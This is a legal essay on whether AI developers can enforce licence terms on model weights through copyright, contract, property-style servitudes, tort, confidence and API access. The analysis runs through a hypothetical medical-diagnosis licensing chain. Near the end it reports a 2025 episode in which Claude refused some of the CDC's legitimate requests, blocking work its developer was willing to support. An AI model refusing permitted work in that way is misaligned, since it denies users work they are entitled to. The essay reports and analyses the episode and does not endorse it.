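Developers have sometimes acted as if they owned copyright in their weights. In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the notices. Chae and colleagues note that there is no settled precedent on whether copyright protects weights, though they too think protection unlikely.

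The case against copyright in the weights is strongest for a large general-purpose model trained mainly on web material. Finch might have a slightly stronger claim if its staff had written thousands of clinical examples by hand, but copyright in those examples would not automatically extend to the weights trained on them. If there is no copyright in the weights, Appleby does not need anyone's permission to copy them. Henderson and Lemley think a traditional open-source licence is then "relatively meaningless".

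### Originality, section 9(3) and database right in the UK

Ordinary English copyright raises much the same problem. The 1988 Act protects original literary works, which include tables, compilations and computer programs, and defines the author as the person who creates the work. A work is original if it is the author's own intellectual creation, meaning the author made free and creative choices. The threshold is low. In *THJ v Sheridan* (2023), the Court of Appeal found that fairly modest choices about how to display financial charts on screen met it. But a person has to make those choices, and choices dictated by technical function do not count.

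Weights may at least count as a computer program. In 2024, the Court of Appeal treated a neural network's weights as a set of instructions for a computer in *Emotional Perception*, a patent case. The Supreme Court changed the test for patents when it decided the case in 2026, but it also regarded a neural network as a program. If the same approach applied in copyright, it would identify the type of work but would not show that the work was original.

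If a computer generates a literary work that has no human author, section 9(3) of the 1988 Act treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it as its author. The copyright lasts 50 years. Dunmore assembled the data, hired the engineers and paid for the computing, so it seems an obvious candidate for author. In *Nova v Mazooma* (2006), one of the few cases on the section, the High Court held that the designer of a computer pool game had made the arrangements for the images on the screen, and that the player had not.

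However, the work must still be original. If originality requires a person's creative choices, a work without a human author can never qualify, and section 9(3) protects nothing. If courts instead kept the older English test of skill, labour and judgment for these works, weights might qualify easily. English courts have not resolved this conflict, and Parliament may make it irrelevant by abolishing section 9(3) protection. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government favoured abolition unless there was evidence that the protection was useful. Legislation to abolish it would also have to deal with existing works.

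British law has a separate database right, which lasts 15 years and protects substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. It does not require creativity. The right seems to fit model weights poorly, however much a developer has spent on training. A database must consist of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight has no meaning outside its model. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the European Court of Justice also held that investment in collecting existing data counts but investment in creating data does not, and training creates the weights.

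A database right could more plausibly protect Dunmore's training dataset, but Appleby never receives it. The right also requires a sufficient connection with the UK, so many American and Chinese developers would not qualify. The United States has no equivalent right.

Whether Appleby infringes copyright also depends on the law of the country where it makes the copy. If section 9(3) protects weights, Dunmore might have a claim when Appleby runs its app on a server in London but not when it runs the same app on one in Virginia.

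### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

In the leading English case on model weights, Getty, a picture agency, complained that Stability AI had used its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. The dispute was about whether the weights infringed other people's copyright, and the High Court did not have to decide whether Stability owned a copyright in them.

By the end of the trial, Getty had accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and had abandoned its claims about training and outputs. Its database right claim fell away at the same time, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. That claim was about Getty's collection of pictures, so a ruling on it would not have decided whether model weights can be a database. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) emphasises that the court never decided whether unlicensed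 training on copyright works is infringement.

In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a later High Court ruling on the form of the order, Joanna Smith J dismissed the abandoned claims but required the order to state that Getty had abandoned them, so that no one could suggest afterwards that the court had ruled on them.

Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which includes importing or distributing an "infringing copy" made by somebody else. In the main judgment, published by The National Archives, the judge agreed with Getty that an intangible thing such as a file could be an infringing copy, and that downloading weights to a computer in the UK would count as importing them. But an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and she found that the final weights of Stable Diffusion never had. She described them as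 "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

Appleby could quote that description against Dunmore, because it seems to describe something no person wrote. It would also make it harder for Dunmore to claim that its weights embody a dataset it had compiled. But the judge was explaining why the weights did not contain Getty's photographs, and that finding is compatible with a separate copyright in the weights.

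The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she called a novel and important point on which reasonable lawyers might differ. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, but the appeal's scope is limited, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. If Getty wins, the owners of works used in training could gain rights against people who import or distribute the weights, but Dunmore would not gain a copyright. The ruling could also add to Appleby's difficulties, since Chae and colleagues note that people with rights in the training data may still bring claims when the developer has licensed the weights permissively.

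### Pre-emption of contract claims in the United States

A developer without copyright can still sue the people who agreed to its terms, but in the United States even that claim may fail because federal law pre-empts, or displaces, some state law. Copyright law is federal, and contract law is mainly state law. The Copyright Act displaces state-law claims equivalent to copyright claims, as Vizio argued against the Software Freedom Conservancy. Most courts treat a state claim as equivalent unless it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind. Under conflict pre-emption, courts can also displace a claim that would obstruct the Act's purposes.

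Many courts agree that the Copyright Act can pre-empt claims over material it does not protect. Congress left facts, ideas and processes unprotected so that everyone could use them, and Henderson and Lemley argue that private terms should not be able to restrict that use. In *Dunlap v G&L Holding* (2004), however, the Eleventh Circuit held that a claim over ideas fell outside the Act and so survived. Henderson and Lemley hope other courts will ignore the decision. But if weights are only a process, a court that followed *Dunlap* might let Dunmore's contract claim proceed.

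*ProCD v Zeidenberg* (1996) is the main authority for enforcing such contracts. ProCD had compiled listings from thousands of telephone directories and sold them on disc, with a cheaper version for non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheaper version and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but enforced the licence. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that copyright is a right against the world, while a contract affects only its parties and "strangers may do as they please".

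Many courts have followed *ProCD*, but its reasoning is awkward for a developer that wants to bind a whole chain. Dunmore's contract with Finch escapes copyright preemption because it does not bind Appleby. If Dunmore makes everyone accept its terms before obtaining the weights, its contracts start to resemble the right against the world that Judge Easterbrook distinguished from contract.

In *ML Genius v Google* (2022), the Second Circuit was less willing to let a contract substitute for copyright. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of displaying transcriptions copied from its site in breach of its terms of use. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the people who did. The court held that the Copyright Act displaced the contract claim because Genius was trying to control the reproduction of copyrighted material. The Supreme Court declined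 to hear the case in 2023, leaving the disagreement between the circuits unresolved.

The law is less certain in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. In *Best Carpet Values v Google* (2024), the court held that copyright law displaced a claim for payment by website owners who objected to Google covering part of their pages with its own material. The owners had no actual agreement with Google on the point, so the case is a limited guide to terms that a user has clicked to accept.

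A few months later, Judge Alsup, a trial judge in California, relied on conflict pre-emption in *X Corp v Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold the data. X had only a non-exclusive licence from its users, so it sued for breach of its terms and on other state-law grounds. The judge held that the claims based on collecting and selling data would let X "entrench its own private copyright system". In his view, X was trying to exclude others from material it did not own, to deprive them of fair use (the American defence for some unlicensed copying), and to control facts such as user names that Congress had left free. He also considered the scale of the terms, distinguishing a contract negotiated between two businesses from standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people.

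### Responsible-use terms and bans on competition

Henderson and Lemley think bans on competition are the terms most vulnerable to pre-emption. A developer that forbids people to train a rival on its model's outputs is trying, like Genius, to control the reuse of material it does not own. They also find it inconsistent that many AI companies defend their own training on other people's work as fair use while forbidding others to learn from their models in a similar way. A ban on commercial use is somewhat safer, because some courts treat it like a promise to pay for commercial use, and the court in *ProCD* upheld such a ban.

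Responsible-use terms, such as bans on fraud, impersonation or unsafe medical advice, have a better chance of surviving pre-emption. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that runs a disinformation campaign by copying social media posts into ChatGPT and posting the replies. The group copies text that OpenAI does not own, which points towards pre-emption. But OpenAI would be objecting to the purpose of the posts and the harm they cause, which arguably supplies the extra element needed to avoid pre-emption. Judge Alsup likewise accepted that state privacy laws could survive because they protect something other than control over copying. Dunmore can make a similar argument about patient safety.

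Calling a term a safety measure does not always protect it. Henderson and Lemley note that Midjourney, which runs an image generator, once had a term aimed at users who knowingly infringed others' intellectual property. That term is about copying, whatever its wider purpose.

The rules on conditions and the rules on pre-emption therefore tend to favour opposite kinds of term. Attribution is closely tied to distributing the weights, so it works well as a copyright condition. If the weights have no copyright, the same tie makes a contractual attribution duty look like an attempt to recreate copyright by contract, and Henderson and Lemley put naming requirements for copies among the terms at risk. The ban on unsupervised diagnosis has little to do with copying, which makes it a poor condition under *MDY* but a fairly safe contractual promise. This ban, the safety term Dunmore cares about most,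 is therefore likely to bind only those who agreed to it.

### Whether English law has an equivalent

In England, which has no federal copyright law to displace contract law, the 1988 Act makes particular contract terms void. For example, a contract cannot stop a lawful user of a computer program from observing, studying and testing how it works to discover the ideas behind it. If weights count as a program, a developer could not forbid all such testing by someone already entitled to run the model.

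The litigation between SAS Institute and World Programming shows how far English and American law can differ. World Programming bought learning editions of SAS's statistical software, studied how they behaved and wrote a competing program. In 2013 the English Court of Appeal refused to let SAS use its licence terms to prevent that study. In 2017 an American appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, upheld SAS's claim for breach of its licence, and the resulting award was about $79 million. American courts therefore do not always reject terms that restrict competitors.

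Where no intellectual property right exists, English law may leave a developer freer to restrict users by contract than American law does. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison website had taken flight data from Ryanair's site after accepting terms that forbade it. The European Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor database right protected the data, the rules safeguarding users of protected databases did not apply, so Ryanair could restrict users by contract. The decision predates Brexit, and English courts would normally still follow it. By contrast, the Second Circuit did not let Genius, which lacked copyright, enforce its contractual restrictions.

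Under the doctrine of restraint of trade, English courts can also refuse to enforce a term that restricts someone's business more than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest. Competition law may apply too. A permanent ban on developing any competing model would be open to challenge. Dunmore could more easily defend the requirement for a clinician's supervision, because Appleby could still sell its app to clinics that complied.

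## Whether a restriction can attach to the model itself, as a covenant attaches to land

Dunmore's ban on unsupervised diagnosis would be much more useful if it stayed with the weights whoever held them, as Lund's alcohol ban stays with the shop. Property lawyers use the term "servitude" for a burden that passes with a thing. Owners have tried to create servitudes over tobacco, tyres, ships, record players and books, usually without success. *Keppell v Bailey* (1834) concerned a promise that an ironworks would take its limestone from one quarry. Lord Brougham accepted that people could bind themselves however they liked, but did not think they could attach new kinds of burden to property at their "fancy and caprice".

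### Conditions printed on goods

Taddy, a tobacco manufacturer, printed notices on its boxes and invoices that barred retailers from selling below its list prices, and under which anyone who accepted the goods made a contract with Taddy to that effect. Sterious, a retailer, knew about the notices but bought some of the tobacco from a wholesaler and sold it for less. In *Taddy v Sterious* (1904), the High Court found no contract between the two companies and held that such conditions "do not run with goods" (Van Houweling 2008, *The New Servitudes*).

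The Court of Appeal agreed later that year in *McGruther v Pitcher*, where a manufacturer of shoe heel pads had printed a minimum price inside the lid of each box. Romer LJ said that a seller could not bind every later buyer by printing a condition on the goods or their packaging. A licence file distributed with Finch's weights seems similar to a condition printed on packaging.

In *Dunlop v Selfridge* (1915), Dunlop sold tyres to a wholesaler, Dew, which promised to make retailers keep to Dunlop's prices. Selfridge, a department store, promised Dew that it would do so and would pay Dunlop £5 for each tyre it sold too cheaply. Selfridge broke the promise. Although the terms had passed down the chain as Dunlop planned, the House of Lords held that Dunlop could not sue, because it was not a party to Selfridge's contract with Dew and had given Selfridge nothing in return. The *Contracts (Rights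 of Third Parties) Act 1999* might now help a company in Dunlop's position, although competition law generally forbids this kind of price-fixing.

All three cases concerned prices, so the judges may have disliked price-fixing more than conditions attached to goods. MacCormack argued in a *Sydney Law Review* note (1960) that the cases left open whether a restriction on the use of goods could bind a later owner. Dunmore's ban is a restriction on use, and the main English authorities on such restrictions concern ships.

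### Ships under charter

In *De Mattos v Gibson* (1858), a merchant had chartered a ship to carry coal to Suez. Gibson, who knew about the charter, took a mortgage over the ship and later wanted to sell it. The court granted a temporary injunction to stop him from interfering with the voyage. Knight Bruce LJ said that, as a general rule, a person who acquires land or movable property knowing of an earlier contract about its use may not use it inconsistently with that contract if doing so would cause the other party material damage. The merchant lost at the full hearing because the shipowner could not have completed the voyage anyway, but later claimants relied on the judge's statement.

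It seems to describe Appleby quite well. Finch agreed with Dunmore to use the weights only in certain ways, and if Appleby has read the licence, it acquired them knowing this.

The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, applied the rule in the *Strathcona* case in 1925. Dominion Coal had chartered a ship for ten years from 1914, and by 1920 the ship had changed owners several times. The new owner had agreed to respect the charter but then refused. The court granted an injunction against using the ship inconsistently with the charter. The summary in Lloyd's Law Reports' *Lord Strathcona Steamship Co., Ltd. v. Dominion Coal Co., Ltd* (1925) describes the owner as a constructive trustee, meaning the law required it to hold the ship partly for Dominion Coal's benefit. The court also said a claimant must still have an interest in the thing. It did not define that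 interest, and MacCormack complained that nobody could tell which parts of its reasoning were essential.

In *Port Line v Ben Line* (1958) Diplock J refused to follow *Strathcona*, which he thought was wrong. Port Line had chartered a ship whose owner then sold it to Ben Line. Ben Line knew that the charter existed but had never read it. During the Suez crisis the government requisitioned the ship for about three months and paid compensation to Ben Line, and Port Line claimed the money. Diplock J added that even if *Strathcona* was right, it applied only to a buyer who actually knew of the charterer's rights when it bought the ship, and it allowed the charterer only to restrain use inconsistent with the charter. On this view, Dunmore would have no claim if Appleby knew that the weights came with some sort of licence but never opened the file.

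Browne-Wilkinson J was more sympathetic to the rule in *Swiss Bank v Lloyds Bank* (1979). A borrower had promised to repay a loan from Swiss Bank out of certain securities, then used them as collateral for a debt to Lloyds. The judge treated *De Mattos* as equity's counterpart to the tort (a civil wrong that does not depend on a promise) of interfering with a contract. He too required actual knowledge at the time of acquisition, which Lloyds did not have. He found for Swiss Bank on another ground, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision, according to the law reporting body ICLR. The appeals were decided on that other ground, so they neither confirmed nor rejected his account of *De Mattos*.

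The charter cases also differ from Dunmore's because a charterer needs a particular ship to carry its cargo, and loses the use of it if the new owner sends it elsewhere. Dunmore does not need the copy of the weights on Appleby's server. A court that looked for an interest in that copy, as the Privy Council looked for one in the ship in *Strathcona*, would probably find that Dunmore has none.

### Patented and copyright works

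A seller that owns a patent has sometimes been able to do what Taddy could not. The Privy Council's *National Phonograph Company of Australia Limited v Menck* (1911) concerned a company that sold Edison phonographs through dealers, all of whom had to sign an agreement about prices and competing products. The company removed one dealer, Menck, from its list for allegedly breaching the agreement by swapping one of its phonographs for another phonograph and 21 records, but he went on selling phonographs. The Privy Council found that the swap did not breach the agreement, so the company had no right to remove him, and that he had no remaining contractual duties to it.

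But Menck still lost on the patent claim. The company argued that its restrictions ran with the phonographs and bound even a buyer who had never heard of them, while Menck argued that only a contract could bind him. The Privy Council rejected both positions. It held that a patentee may limit the permission it gives when it sells an article, and that a buyer who knows of the limit at the time of purchase must respect it. Menck knew of the limits because he had signed the dealers' agreement.

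The judgment also rejects the distinction MacCormack later drew between restrictions on price and restrictions on use. Lord Shaw called *Taddy* "plainly sound" and said that an owner of ordinary goods was not bound, simply as owner, by restrictions on using or selling them. This is hard to reconcile with *Strathcona*, where Lord Shaw also gave the judgment.

In *Barker v Stickney* (1919), an author had sold the copyright in a book outright to a publisher in return for royalties. Stickney later acquired the copyright knowing about the royalty agreement, but the Court of Appeal held that he did not have to pay the author. A contributor to the Law Gazette quotes Scrutton LJ's advice that authors should "keep the copyright themselves" and grant only a right to publish that depends on payment. AI developers similarly keep whatever rights they have and grant limited permission in their licences,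 but this does not help a developer that has no copyright.

### Exhaustion after a sale

Even a valid copyright or patent gives its owner less control over a copy once the owner has sold it. Lawyers call this exhaustion, or in American copyright law the first-sale doctrine. In *Bobbs-Merrill v Straus* (1908), a publisher printed a notice in a book setting the price at one dollar and warning that the publisher would treat a cheaper sale as copyright infringement. The US Supreme Court held that the publisher's right to control sales of a copy ended when it first sold that copy.

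The same court took longer to settle the rule for patents. In 1873 it refused to enforce a territorial limit against an undertaker who had bought patented coffin lids in Boston and used them elsewhere. But in 1912 it enforced a notice on a duplicating machine restricting it to the manufacturer's ink and supplies. Five years later it overruled that decision in a case about film projectors.

In *Impression Products v Lexmark* (2017), Lexmark had sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Another company refilled and resold the cartridges. The US Supreme Court held that Lexmark gave up its patent rights in each cartridge when it sold it, though it might still be able to sue its own customers for breach of contract. The High Court of Australia relied on this decision in *Calidad Pty Ltd v Seiko Epson Corporation* (2020), which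 also concerned refilled printer cartridges, when it abandoned the rule in *Menck* by four judges to three.

The Court of Justice of the European Union extended exhaustion to downloaded software in *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012). Oracle's customers paid once for a permanent licence and downloaded the software from its website. UsedSoft bought and resold unwanted licences, although Oracle's terms said they were not transferable. The court treated the original transaction as a sale, so Oracle could not prevent the resale of that copy. The buyer could make the copies needed to run the program, but the reseller had to make their own copy unusable.

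These rules are unlikely to free Appleby from Dunmore's ban. Dunmore charges nothing for its weights, whereas the court in *UsedSoft* stressed that Oracle had received a payment reflecting the value of the copy. Finch also keeps its own copy when Appleby downloads another. In the United States, Appleby would also face *Vernor v Autodesk* (2010), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a software customer was a licensee, not an owner who could resell the copy, because the terms described a licence and significantly restricted transfer and use.

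Exhaustion could matter more if Appleby sold a diagnostic device with the weights stored inside it. A clinic that bought the device second-hand would look much more like the buyer of a Lexmark cartridge. Dunmore could reply that it had only licensed the weights, even if Appleby had sold the device.

### The case for and against servitudes on goods

Zechariah Chafee, an American law professor, wrote the classic article on the subject, *Equitable Servitudes on Chattels*, in 1928 (chattels are movable goods). He supported servitudes on goods but raised the objection that land changes hands fairly rarely, after careful checks on who owns it and what burdens it carries, while people buy most goods quickly. When he returned to the topic in 1956, he gave this difference more weight and urged courts to hesitate before imposing new burdens on later owners.

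Van Houweling notes that most of the restrictions courts refused to enforce were printed on the goods, so buyers had notice of them in the ordinary sense. But reading and understanding a label takes time, which is harder to justify for a cheap purchase than for a house. In 1917 the US Supreme Court thought few buyers would read the restrictions printed on a plate fixed to a record player, and even fewer would understand them. If such restrictions were valid, buyers of unrestricted goods would also have to check for them, and most goods have no public register like the one for land.

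In *Personal Property Servitudes on the Internet of Things* (2016), Christina Mulligan uses information costs to explain why the law treats land and goods differently. Mulligan points out that goods, unlike land, are small, easy to move and often interchangeable. A buyer may have trouble finding out which of two identical watches carries a restriction.

Van Houweling also worries about restrictions that outlast their purpose and about harm to others, such as reduced competition. These problems get worse when a restriction binds remote owners for a long time or appears on most of the products in a market. D'Onfro (2024), in *Contract-wrapped property*, observes that companies used to restricting software this way have begun to do the same with goods that contain no software.

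Klerman and Bechtold, in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited* (2024), argue that technology has made many of the old objections to servitudes on personal property out of date. A buyer could scan a tag and look up any restrictions in an electronic register. Whoever benefits from a restriction would have to pay to register and renew it, so worthless restrictions would disappear. They call their article the first sustained argument for such servitudes, although Van Houweling cites a 2004 article by Glen Robinson that had already argued for enforcing them generally.

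Kochan (2025), in *Should Property Law Evolve to Recognize Personal Property Servitudes?*, supports their proposal and argues that sellers have a reason to avoid pointless restrictions, because they will usually have to accept less money for restricted goods. Some restrictions may even add value. Kochan imagines an artist who forbids anyone to remove a painting from its original frame, which lets later owners promise buyers that the frame is authentic.

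Model weights would be easier to register than watches. A program can calculate a short fingerprint from a file, and anyone with an identical copy will get the same result. Appleby could look up the fingerprint and find Dunmore's ban in seconds. But fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, so Appleby would find nothing for Finch's version unless Finch had registered it too. Hugging Face already shows a licence on many model pages, but it generally relies on the uploader to state it correctly. The argument from price applies only partly to free weights, because Dunmore loses no sales revenue when it adds a ban, though it may lose users to a less restricted model.

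Van Houweling also distinguishes between a person who buys a book to read and a company that wants to print copies. The reader needs no permission from the copyright owner, while the company does and can reasonably be expected to study the terms. Carrow is like the reader because it only uses an app. Appleby is like the printing company if Dunmore has copyright in the weights. If Dunmore has none, Appleby needs no more permission than a shop selling Taddy's tobacco, and the argument for making it investigate old restrictions is much weaker.

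### The *Swift* test applied to acceptable-use terms

*P & A Swift Investments* sets out a test for identifying the lease covenants that touch and concern land. No court has applied it to a model licence, but as an analogy it helps to show which acceptable-use terms protect the model and which protect the developer's other interests.

The test assumes that the landlord has a reversion, as Lund has in the shop. Dunmore will get nothing back from Finch, and its own copy of the weights will work just as well whatever Finch does. A scandal over Finch's version may hurt Dunmore's business, but that does not give Dunmore an interest in Finch's copy.

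Copyright is the closest equivalent to a reversion. When a licence ends, the owner regains the full power to exclude the former licensee, much as a landlord regains possession. The owner can also sell the copyright, as a landlord can sell the freehold. For the rest of the analogy, suppose that Dunmore does have copyright in the weights and sells it to another company, Quill.

Under the first part of the test, a covenant must benefit only the current owner and be of no use to Dunmore after the sale. The diagnosis ban does not fit this requirement well. It mainly protects patients, and Dunmore might still want it after the sale because people would remember that Dunmore trained the model. Quill could answer that a reputation for dangerous diagnoses would reduce the model's value, just as a rowdy bar might reduce the value of Lund's shop.

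Whether a ban on building rival models can attach to the model depends largely on its wording. A promise not to compete with Dunmore by name would fail because it would still benefit Dunmore after the sale. A promise not to compete with whoever owned the model would be more likely to succeed. The petrol ties in Estates Gazette's report of *Caerns* were worded similarly, covering fuel that the landlord marketed "from time to time".

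Under the second part, the covenant must affect the property's nature, quality, value or manner of use. The diagnosis ban plainly affects how people use the model. So do the terms in Stable Diffusion's licence, quoted by Henderson and Lemley, that forbid harassing people or exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups. A duty to display "Built with Llama" on a website has less to do with the weights. A ban on training rival models with a model's answers concerns what happens to the answers after they leave the model, much like a covenant about where a baker may sell bread baked in Lund's shop.

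A term fails the third part if the parties express it to be personal. A duty to compensate "Meta" for claims made against it, for example, looks personal unless the licence extends the duty to later owners. Meta also requires companies to ask for a separate licence if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when it released the model. That requirement may be personal to the licensee, because it depends on who the licensee was on that date.

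The fourth part allows some promises to pay money. The Technology Innovation Institute first released its Falcon 40B model in 2023 under a licence with a 10% royalty on certain revenue above $1 million, but soon switched to Apache 2.0. Such a royalty is close to rent, because the licensee pays to use the model. A fixed penalty paid to a charity for each breach of the policy would be harder to connect to the model.

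### *Tulk v Moxhay* applied to the weights

The rule for restrictive covenants in *Tulk v Moxhay* may be a better comparison, because Appleby is not taking over Finch's licence as Ames took over Tate's lease. Under that rule, the covenant must be negative in substance and protect property belonging to the person enforcing it.

The diagnosis ban is negative because Appleby can comply by switching off the diagnosis feature. Some other terms only look negative. Meta's Llama policies forbid users to "fail to appropriately disclose" known dangers of their systems, which in effect requires them to write and publish warnings. Open RAIL-M expressly imposes a positive duty to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. A flow-down clause is also positive if it obliges Finch to put a term in its contracts. Dunmore could turn it into a restriction by forbidding Finch to distribute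 the weights without that term.

The requirement that a covenant protect property is a bigger problem. In *Tulk*, Lord Cottenham wanted to keep the seller's remaining land from becoming "worthless" (judgment reproduced in Legal Guide's *Covenants & Successors*). Appleby's unsupervised diagnoses do not make Dunmore's copy of the weights worthless. They may damage Dunmore's reputation, but *Tulk* protects land rather than reputation. In *Formby v Barker* (1903), where a seller had sold all his land, the court treated the buyer's promise about its use as personal and refused to enforce it against a later owner.

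*London County Council v Allen* (1914) is perhaps the closest English case to Dunmore's. A builder promised the council not to build on land that the council wanted to keep free for a road. Mrs Allen acquired some of the land and built houses on it. The Court of Appeal held that the council could not enforce the promise against her because it owned no nearby land that the promise benefited. Scrutton J regretted that a public body should lose on this ground after imposing a restriction for the public good. Parliament later gave some public bodies the power to enforce such covenants without owning land. Dunmore also has a public purpose, protecting patients, but it has no land that its restriction benefits and no statutory power to enforce the restriction without it.

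The analogy with *Tulk* is somewhat stronger for commercial restrictions, such as a ban on competition, than for the safety term. If Appleby used the weights to build a cheaper rival to Dunmore's own service, Dunmore's retained copy would earn less.

Appleby's knowledge of the ban would not solve the problem. According to Estates Gazette, the House of Lords refused in *Rhone v Stephens* to turn the equitable rule into "a rule of notice".

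### Inducing a breach of contract

A person who persuades someone else to break a contract can be liable even if they promised nothing themselves. In *Lumley v Gye* (1853) a theatre manager persuaded the singer Johanna Wagner to abandon her exclusive contract with a rival, and the court allowed the rival to sue him. Dunmore could rely on this tort without owning copyright in the weights, but only if somebody had broken a contract.

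The defendant must also know about the contract. 33 Bedford Row's *Tort of Inducing a Breach of Contract (Collatory Case)* quotes Lord Hodge's formulation, which refers to a person who knows the contract's terms and induces a breach "without lawful justification". The House of Lords clarified the required intention in *OBG v Allan* (2007). According to HSF Kramer (2007), the defendant must want the breach for its own sake or as a means to something else.

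In one of the appeals decided with *OBG*, an honest mistake protected the defendant. Two employees of a property company diverted a development opportunity to their own joint venture, and an outsider lent money for the purchase. According to BAILII's text of the judgment, the lender knew that the employees owed duties to the company but wrongly thought they would not be breaking them. The House of Lords held that he was not liable. Estates Gazette's *Mainstream Properties Ltd v Young and others* adds that liability under this tort is accessory, meaning it depends on a wrong committed by the person who made the contract.

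Suppose Finch has promised Dunmore that it will impose the diagnosis ban on anyone it supplies. Appleby, which has read that promise, offers Finch money for a copy without the ban. If Finch agrees, Dunmore can sue Finch for breach of contract and Appleby for inducing it. If Finch had already published the weights without the ban and Appleby downloaded them, Appleby would not have caused the breach. It would risk liability only if it later persuaded Finch to break the contract again, perhaps by supplying an update without the ban.

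English courts have used this tort to control resales of goods. In *British Motor Trade Association v Salvadori* (1949), new cars were scarce after the Second World War, and buyers had to promise not to resell them for a period. Dealers who knew about the promises bought the cars anyway. The High Court held the dealers liable because they had knowingly taken part in the original buyers' breaches, not because the restriction attached to the cars.

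Carrow has a better defence, because nobody there has heard of Dunmore. Dunmore could remove part of that defence by sending Carrow a copy of its contract with Appleby. Suppose that contract forbids Appleby from letting clinics use the app for unsupervised diagnosis. If Carrow then asks Appleby to switch off the screen that requires a clinician's approval, and Appleby does so, Dunmore has a plausible claim against Carrow. If Carrow carries on as before, Dunmore would find it harder to show that Carrow induced a breach. Carrow could also say it had taken legal advice and honestly believed that the contract allowed its use.

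The academic lawyer G. H. Treitel suggested in 1958 that this tort could serve much of the purpose of the *De Mattos* rule. MacCormack objected that it would help only in a limited number of cases, because the claimant had to prove knowledge, intention and actual damage. Dunmore could also find it difficult to prove actual damage. If Carrow misdiagnoses a patient, the obvious loss is the patient's, and Dunmore may have to show that it lost business or seek an injunction before the harm occurs.

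### Breach of confidence and trade secrets

The law of confidence can bind a stranger more directly. It protects secret information that someone received in circumstances showing they had to keep it secret. The duty extends to a later recipient who knows, or ought to know, that the information is confidential. In another appeal heard with *OBG*, *OK!* magazine had paid for exclusive wedding photographs, and its rival *Hello!* published others that it knew an intruder had taken secretly. The two magazines had no contract with each other, but the House of Lords held by a majority that *Hello!* was liable to *OK!* for breach of confidence.

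Trade secrets have additional protection under the *Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018*. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The weights of an unreleased model could easily qualify. The law does not require an author or creative choices, so the main objections to copyright in weights do not apply.

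Suppose Dunmore keeps its weights secret and gives Finch a copy under a confidentiality agreement, solely to build a tool for supervised diagnosis. One of Finch's engineers sends the file to Appleby. If Appleby knows where the file came from, it cannot use the weights for any purpose without Dunmore's permission. Even if Appleby did not know this when it received them, it will usually have to stop using them once Dunmore tells it. Dunmore could then let Appleby continue on condition that a clinician supervises every diagnosis.

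Dunmore could also enforce a purpose restriction against Finch, because a person who receives secret information for one purpose may not use it for another. Dunmore would still find it hard to enforce the restriction against Carrow, which receives the app's diagnoses rather than the secret weights and does not know that Appleby obtained the weights improperly.

This protection depends on secrecy. In the *Spycatcher* litigation, the British government tried to stop newspapers from reporting the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The House of Lords refused in 1988 to continue the injunctions, largely because the book was already on sale abroad and its contents were widely known. A model would also lose this protection if its weights spread across the internet, even if the first person to post them had broken a promise. In January 2024 an early version of a model from the French company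 Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said a customer's employee had leaked it. Mistral might have had a claim against the leaker, but it could not have made the file secret again.

In the original example, Dunmore publishes its weights for anyone to download, so it cannot claim confidence in them. A click-through licence would not change this if anyone could accept it. Finch could still keep its fine-tuned version secret, along with the clinical notes it used for training. But any claim for misuse of that version would ordinarily belong to Finch, and Finch could license it to Appleby without requiring a clinician to supervise the diagnoses.

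## Access through an API and a chain of deployers

Dunmore has more practical control if it never publishes its weights and Appleby's app instead reaches Finch's version of the model through Dunmore's API. Suppose Appleby has opened its own account with Dunmore, and Carrow, the clinic, still deals only with Appleby.

### A service instead of a file

Appleby and Carrow receive answers from Dunmore's model, but neither holds a copy of the weights. It therefore hardly matters whether a restriction on a file can bind each person who receives it. Dunmore provides a service, and it can refuse any request unless a contract obliges it to answer.

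English land law similarly distinguishes tenants from lodgers. In *Street v Mountford* (1985), the House of Lords explained that a tenant can keep everyone out of the premises, including the landlord, while a lodger lives in rooms that the owner may enter freely to provide services. After letting the shop, Lund needs a legal right to stop Shaw selling wine there, but a hotel owner who objects to a guest's conduct can often just stop serving the guest.

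Some of a host's controls work even on people who have not agreed to any terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection on the ordinary commercial version of Claude, a model developed by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways and runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, neither of which depends on anyone's agreement. It also has users agree to a usage policy.

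In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using this commercial version, and Claude refused some of its requests. The refusals did not depend on whether the CDC had accepted any terms, and they stopped the agency from doing work that Anthropic was willing to support. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem.

Technical controls work best when a request reveals the forbidden use, as a request to write malware often does. Dunmore's ban is harder to enforce this way because Dunmore's servers receive the patient's symptoms and produce the diagnosis, but cannot detect whether a clinician checked it before the patient saw it. Dunmore could train the model to refuse all diagnoses, but that would also block the supervised ones it allows. It could require Appleby's software to confirm that a clinician has signed in, but it would then rely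 on Appleby to report sign-ins truthfully.

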